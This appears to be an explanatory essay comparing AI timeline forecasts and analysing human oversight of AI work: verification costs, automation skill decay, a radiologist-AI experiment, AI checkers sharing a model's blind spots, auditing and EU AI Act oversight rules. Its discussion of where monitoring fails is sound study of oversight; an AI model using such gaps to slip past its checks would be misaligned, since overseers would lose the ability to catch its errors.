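The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

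This definition leaves up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every occupation to people, and those could be the tasks that make a job hard to split. It also allows the AI to cost five times as much as the human labour it replaces. AGI by this definition could therefore arrive without giving firms a financial reason to dismiss anyone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

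Their forecast concerns whole-job replacement, so losses from splitting a job between a person and a machine don't affect it. They count AI as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. This definition compares whole teams, as Imas and colleagues recommend. But a real company can use both, so even if AI meets the definition, the company might keep its human researchers because a mixed team does better.

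| Forecast | What it concerns | Central result | Assumption about bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats top professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Up to a tenth of those tasks may stay with people |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI can take over whole jobs |

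Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between the dates. The institute's survey closed in May, six months before the other forecast. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, which suggests that the experts underestimated the speed of progress.

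Both forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about employment separately. They described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030, but told respondents that regulation or integration problems could still delay its use. In that scenario, the median economist expected US labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI.

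Economists were very unsure about participation in 2050. Their 80% range in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from 45.5% to 61%, even though the scenario fixed what AI could do. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly over what effects highly capable AI will have, and much less over when it will arrive. The survey had no question about how firms would divide the work. Asking the same economists which tasks people would still do in 2050, and why firms would not give those to AI too, would show how much of their disagreement is about bundles.

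## What happens to human oversight roles

Many people expect humans to oversee AI once it does most office work. Oversight could become a lasting occupation, a task within other jobs, or a stage that ends when AI no longer needs it. Which of these happens depends on what the overseer does.

An accountant whose firm uses agents to prepare tax returns might have four oversight roles. She might *check outputs* by reading each finished return, and *supervise running agents* by watching a hundred at work and stopping one that starts sending clients the wrong forms. She might also *handle exceptions* by taking over returns the agents can't deal with, such as one involving a foreign trust, and *carry responsibility* by signing the returns and answering for any mistakes. One person can do all four, but better AI affects each differently.

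### How much work checking leaves

Suppose a report used to take a worker eight hours, but AI now writes it with almost no human time and a person checks it in ten minutes. Those ten minutes are the *verification cost*, the human time and skill needed to check AI output. One overseer can then check as many reports as 48 workers used to write, so employment stays level only if customers buy 48 times as many reports.

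On the same assumptions as in the lawyer example, the price of a report falls by 98%. If sales rise by about 0.5% for each 1% fall in price, about one job in seven remains, but if they rise by about 1.5%, the number of jobs grows sevenfold. But customers' response to small price changes may be a poor guide to their response to one this large.

The figure of 48 also holds only if every report passes. If the overseer has to redo some by hand, that work soon takes more time than the checks.

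| Reports the overseer must redo | Human minutes per report | Former workers whose output one person covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 48 |
| 1% | 15 | 32 |
| 5% | 34 | 14 |
| 20% | 106 | 4.5 |

At a failure rate of 5%, the overseer spends 24 of every 34 minutes writing reports. The overseer is therefore mostly doing the old job, but only on the cases that were hardest for AI, and still needs all the old skills.

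More reliable AI leaves fewer exceptions for people to handle and allows longer chains of AI steps with fewer checks. In the earlier example of a row of identical steps, raising AI's success rate at each step from 90% to 99% cuts the number of checks per step from 0.29 to 0.03. Output would then have to grow about tenfold to keep the same number of checkers busy.

A firm also has to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is faulty, $c$ the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches and fixes, $f$ the share of good outputs that the reviewer spoils by "correcting" them, $L$ the loss from a faulty output and $k$ the cost of the check. If a spoiled output costs as much as one that was faulty from the start, checking pays when

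$$L\,[\,pc-(1-p)f\,] > k$$

A ten-minute check by a reviewer who earns $60 an hour costs $10. If 5% of outputs are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of those and introduces no new errors, checking saves money when a fault would cost more than $250. If only 0.5% are faulty, the threshold rises to $2,500. Firms may therefore stop checking routine work long before AI is perfect, and keep paying for checks where mistakes are very expensive.

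### Whether people can check work they no longer do

People learn what a good scan reading or tax return looks like partly by producing them. These learning spillovers suggest that checking is often not a separate skill, so a firm may not be able to hire people only to check work.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers in factories and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks form a new bundle that nobody designed, and they may not support one another.

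After a process is automated, the operator's remaining tasks are to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. Yet taking over after something has gone wrong calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

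Taking over also requires context. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in without warning lacks that knowledge, and a manager who takes over an agent's half-finished project is in a similar position.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for operators to judge a computer's decisions when the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do.

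*Ironies of Automation* is a short review rather than an experiment, and many of its examples are processes that can get out of control within seconds or minutes. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, and an accountant reading a finished tax return can stop and look something up. The argument therefore applies most directly to people who supervise running agents or handle urgent exceptions, though any reviewer could lose skill through disuse.

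*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which people randomly assigned to use AI gained less skill. Afrouzi and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. It concerns people acquiring skills, so it cannot show how quickly experts lose theirs.

### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

Practising radiologists already have the expertise a reviewer needs. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such experts use AI well. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both, in random order. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with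 a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI, which saw only the X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and it slowed them by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, narrowing the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

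Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.26\,\log(\text{AI's evidence}) + 0.88\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction alone favours disease by nine to one. If the prediction is based on entirely new evidence, the right answer is 69%. If it is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw, the right answer is still 20%. The estimated weights give 34% in both cases, so the radiologist gives new evidence too little weight and counts old evidence twice.

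*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. On average, these radiologists relied on the AI too little, though they still relied on it too much in many cases. In about a quarter of assessments, the AI's prediction contained at least as much new information as it seemed to, and seeing it cut the average error by 0.095, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In the rest, the prediction was less informative than it seemed or moved the radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction, and seeing it raised the average error by 0.03 to 0.04, which roughly cancelled out the gains.

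Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. For one common finding, if missing a disease does enough harm, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases. This would save about half of their time and lead to less harm from errors than having them read every case.

The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and gave probabilities without explanations. A current system could answer a radiologist's questions. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to generative AI and whether training would help. AI support did improve detection in the Swedish mammography trial, but the AI also determined which images got a second reader, so part of the gain may have come from better allocation of radiologists' time.

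### If AI checks AI

Human review can make results worse even when it costs nothing. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and spoils 1% of good outputs. If 5% of outputs are faulty, the reviewer improves the results. If only 0.5% are faulty, the reviewer fixes four outputs in every 1,000 and spoils about ten. Higher stakes would not justify the check in that case, because they increase the harm from spoiled outputs as well as from missed faults.

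People and machines can also interfere with each other. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

A second AI, rather than a person, could check an agent's work. It would not lose concentration after half an hour, and it could read every line of the agent's records. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic alarms for rare events. But outside mathematics, automatic checks can be far too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was with freelance projects.

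An AI checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks, which is especially likely when both are copies of the same model. Suppose one AI gets 5% of outputs wrong and another misses a tenth of those errors. If the misses are random, 0.5% of outputs contain an error that gets through. If half of the errors come from weaknesses that both AIs share, and the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, the figure is 2.75%.

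A human reviewer is most useful for catching errors that both AIs make when the reviewer has information that neither AI has. In the radiologist experiment, that information was the clinical history. Someone who reads only an AI's summary of a case has no such extra information.

Even if AI did all the routine checking, a firm might want people to test the AI, since Bainbridge's question of who notices a broken alarm would still apply. They could redo a random sample of the work. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one fault, whether the firm produces ten thousand outputs or ten million. If the outputs are reports that take eight hours each to redo, the sample would take one person a little over a year. This kind of auditing could last indefinitely, but it would employ few people, and their number would not grow much with output.

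### Where future overseers would learn

Even a small number of overseers must learn the work somewhere. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did then.

Furman had also worked at the council as a junior under President Clinton, tracking economic data, writing memos and drafting reports. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job with senior people directing it. The rest was accompanying the council's chair, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips and once finding him a new tie. Furman thinks AI could not replace the chair, who spends most of the time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

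Furman stresses that the mix of tasks in a job matters more than intelligence or rank. Staff at the National Economic Council, a group of White House advisers, spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He therefore considers most of its junior staff safer from AI than even some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

These are the judgements of one former chair, Furman, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. He also distinguishes whether AI could reproduce the council's past work from what the council should do in future. Still, he says he would not be the person he is today without the experience and mentorship he had as a junior. That early work, which AI could now take over, helped prepare him for the chair's job, which AI could not do.

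Afrouzi and colleagues model this problem across an economy in a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper. In their model, people start as workers, learn faster when there are more tasks for people to do, and become managers once they have learned enough. Managers use technology to create new tasks, which the next generation learns from. Cheaper AI therefore removes some entry-level tasks and helps managers create others.

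Where learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the first, firms automate relatively little, juniors learn a lot, and cheaper AI speeds up learning by helping skilled managers create more work. In the second, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", firms automate heavily, juniors learn little, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Firms make about the same profit in both states, so workers bear almost all of the loss from the trap.

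No single firm has enough reason to prevent this, because workers can take their skills to other employers. At the Council of Economic Advisers, for example, most staff stay only temporarily, so universities and other employers get much of the benefit of what they learn there. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging the creation of new tasks as well as automation. Their model shows that a trap is possible, but they do not estimate whether any economy is close to one.

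Economists disagree about whether juniors and employers could solve the problem themselves. In a model by Garicano and Rayo, as Afrouzi and colleagues describe it, training continues as long as the expert and the novice together gain more from it than it costs to take the novice on. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) argues that many novices cannot accept wages low enough to pay for their training, so firms automate too much entry-level work. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, one worker accepting even a large pay cut would not change how much the whole industry automates. Ide adds that AI assistants could partly make up for missing experience, but might also give juniors less reason to gain it.

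### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems that sift job applications or manage employees' performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and override the system, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*.

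These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they must support the development of that knowledge.

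An employer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines do not exempt systems with a person in the loop. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the rules themselves require human oversight.

A reviewer who does not understand the system, or who has no power to reject its output, would therefore be unlikely to satisfy the EU AI Act. It is less clear whether a capable reviewer who approves everything within seconds would satisfy it. Article 14 mainly governs how developers design a system. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Its most specific oversight rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from data such as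 images of their faces. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Requiring awareness of automation bias also addresses only part of what went wrong in the radiologist experiment. The average radiologist gave the AI too little weight, and a warning against relying on it too much could have made that mistake worse.

The Act also does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could comply by having one person oversee as much work as 48 workers used to produce, provided that the oversight was effective. The Act may keep people responsible for decisions, as sign-off rules do in medicine, without preserving many jobs.

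### Job designs and what they cost

The results of the radiologist experiment support dividing cases between people and AI over having people review everything. This works only if the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, because no person reviews the cases it handles. Radiologists who receive only uncertain cases may also start to expect disease more often, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test how this would affect diagnosis.

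Overseers also need to keep doing some of the work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. In the report-writing example, writing one report a week by hand would take a fifth of an overseer's time, so the overseer would cover the output of about 38 former workers instead of 48. Writing one a month would take about a twentieth of their time. Researchers have not yet established how much practice is enough.

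Bainbridge recommended using simulators to train operators for rare failures. She warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. But a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as known problems. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practice handling failures on the job.

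If an overseer has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work in a way and at a pace that a person can follow. Bainbridge accepted that this might be less efficient. With agents, a firm might have to stop them more often, or give them shorter chains of steps, than the cheapest plan would.

All of this favours making oversight one task in the job of someone who still practises the work. It also means keeping junior jobs that AI could do. Suppose a firm needs ten overseers, each of whom stays for 20 years after five years as a junior. It must replace one every two years. If half of its juniors leave for other employers when they finish training, it needs five in training. At half an overseer's salary each, they would add 25% to the wage bill, even if AI could do all their work. A rival that trained nobody and hired those juniors once qualified would avoid most of that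 cost.
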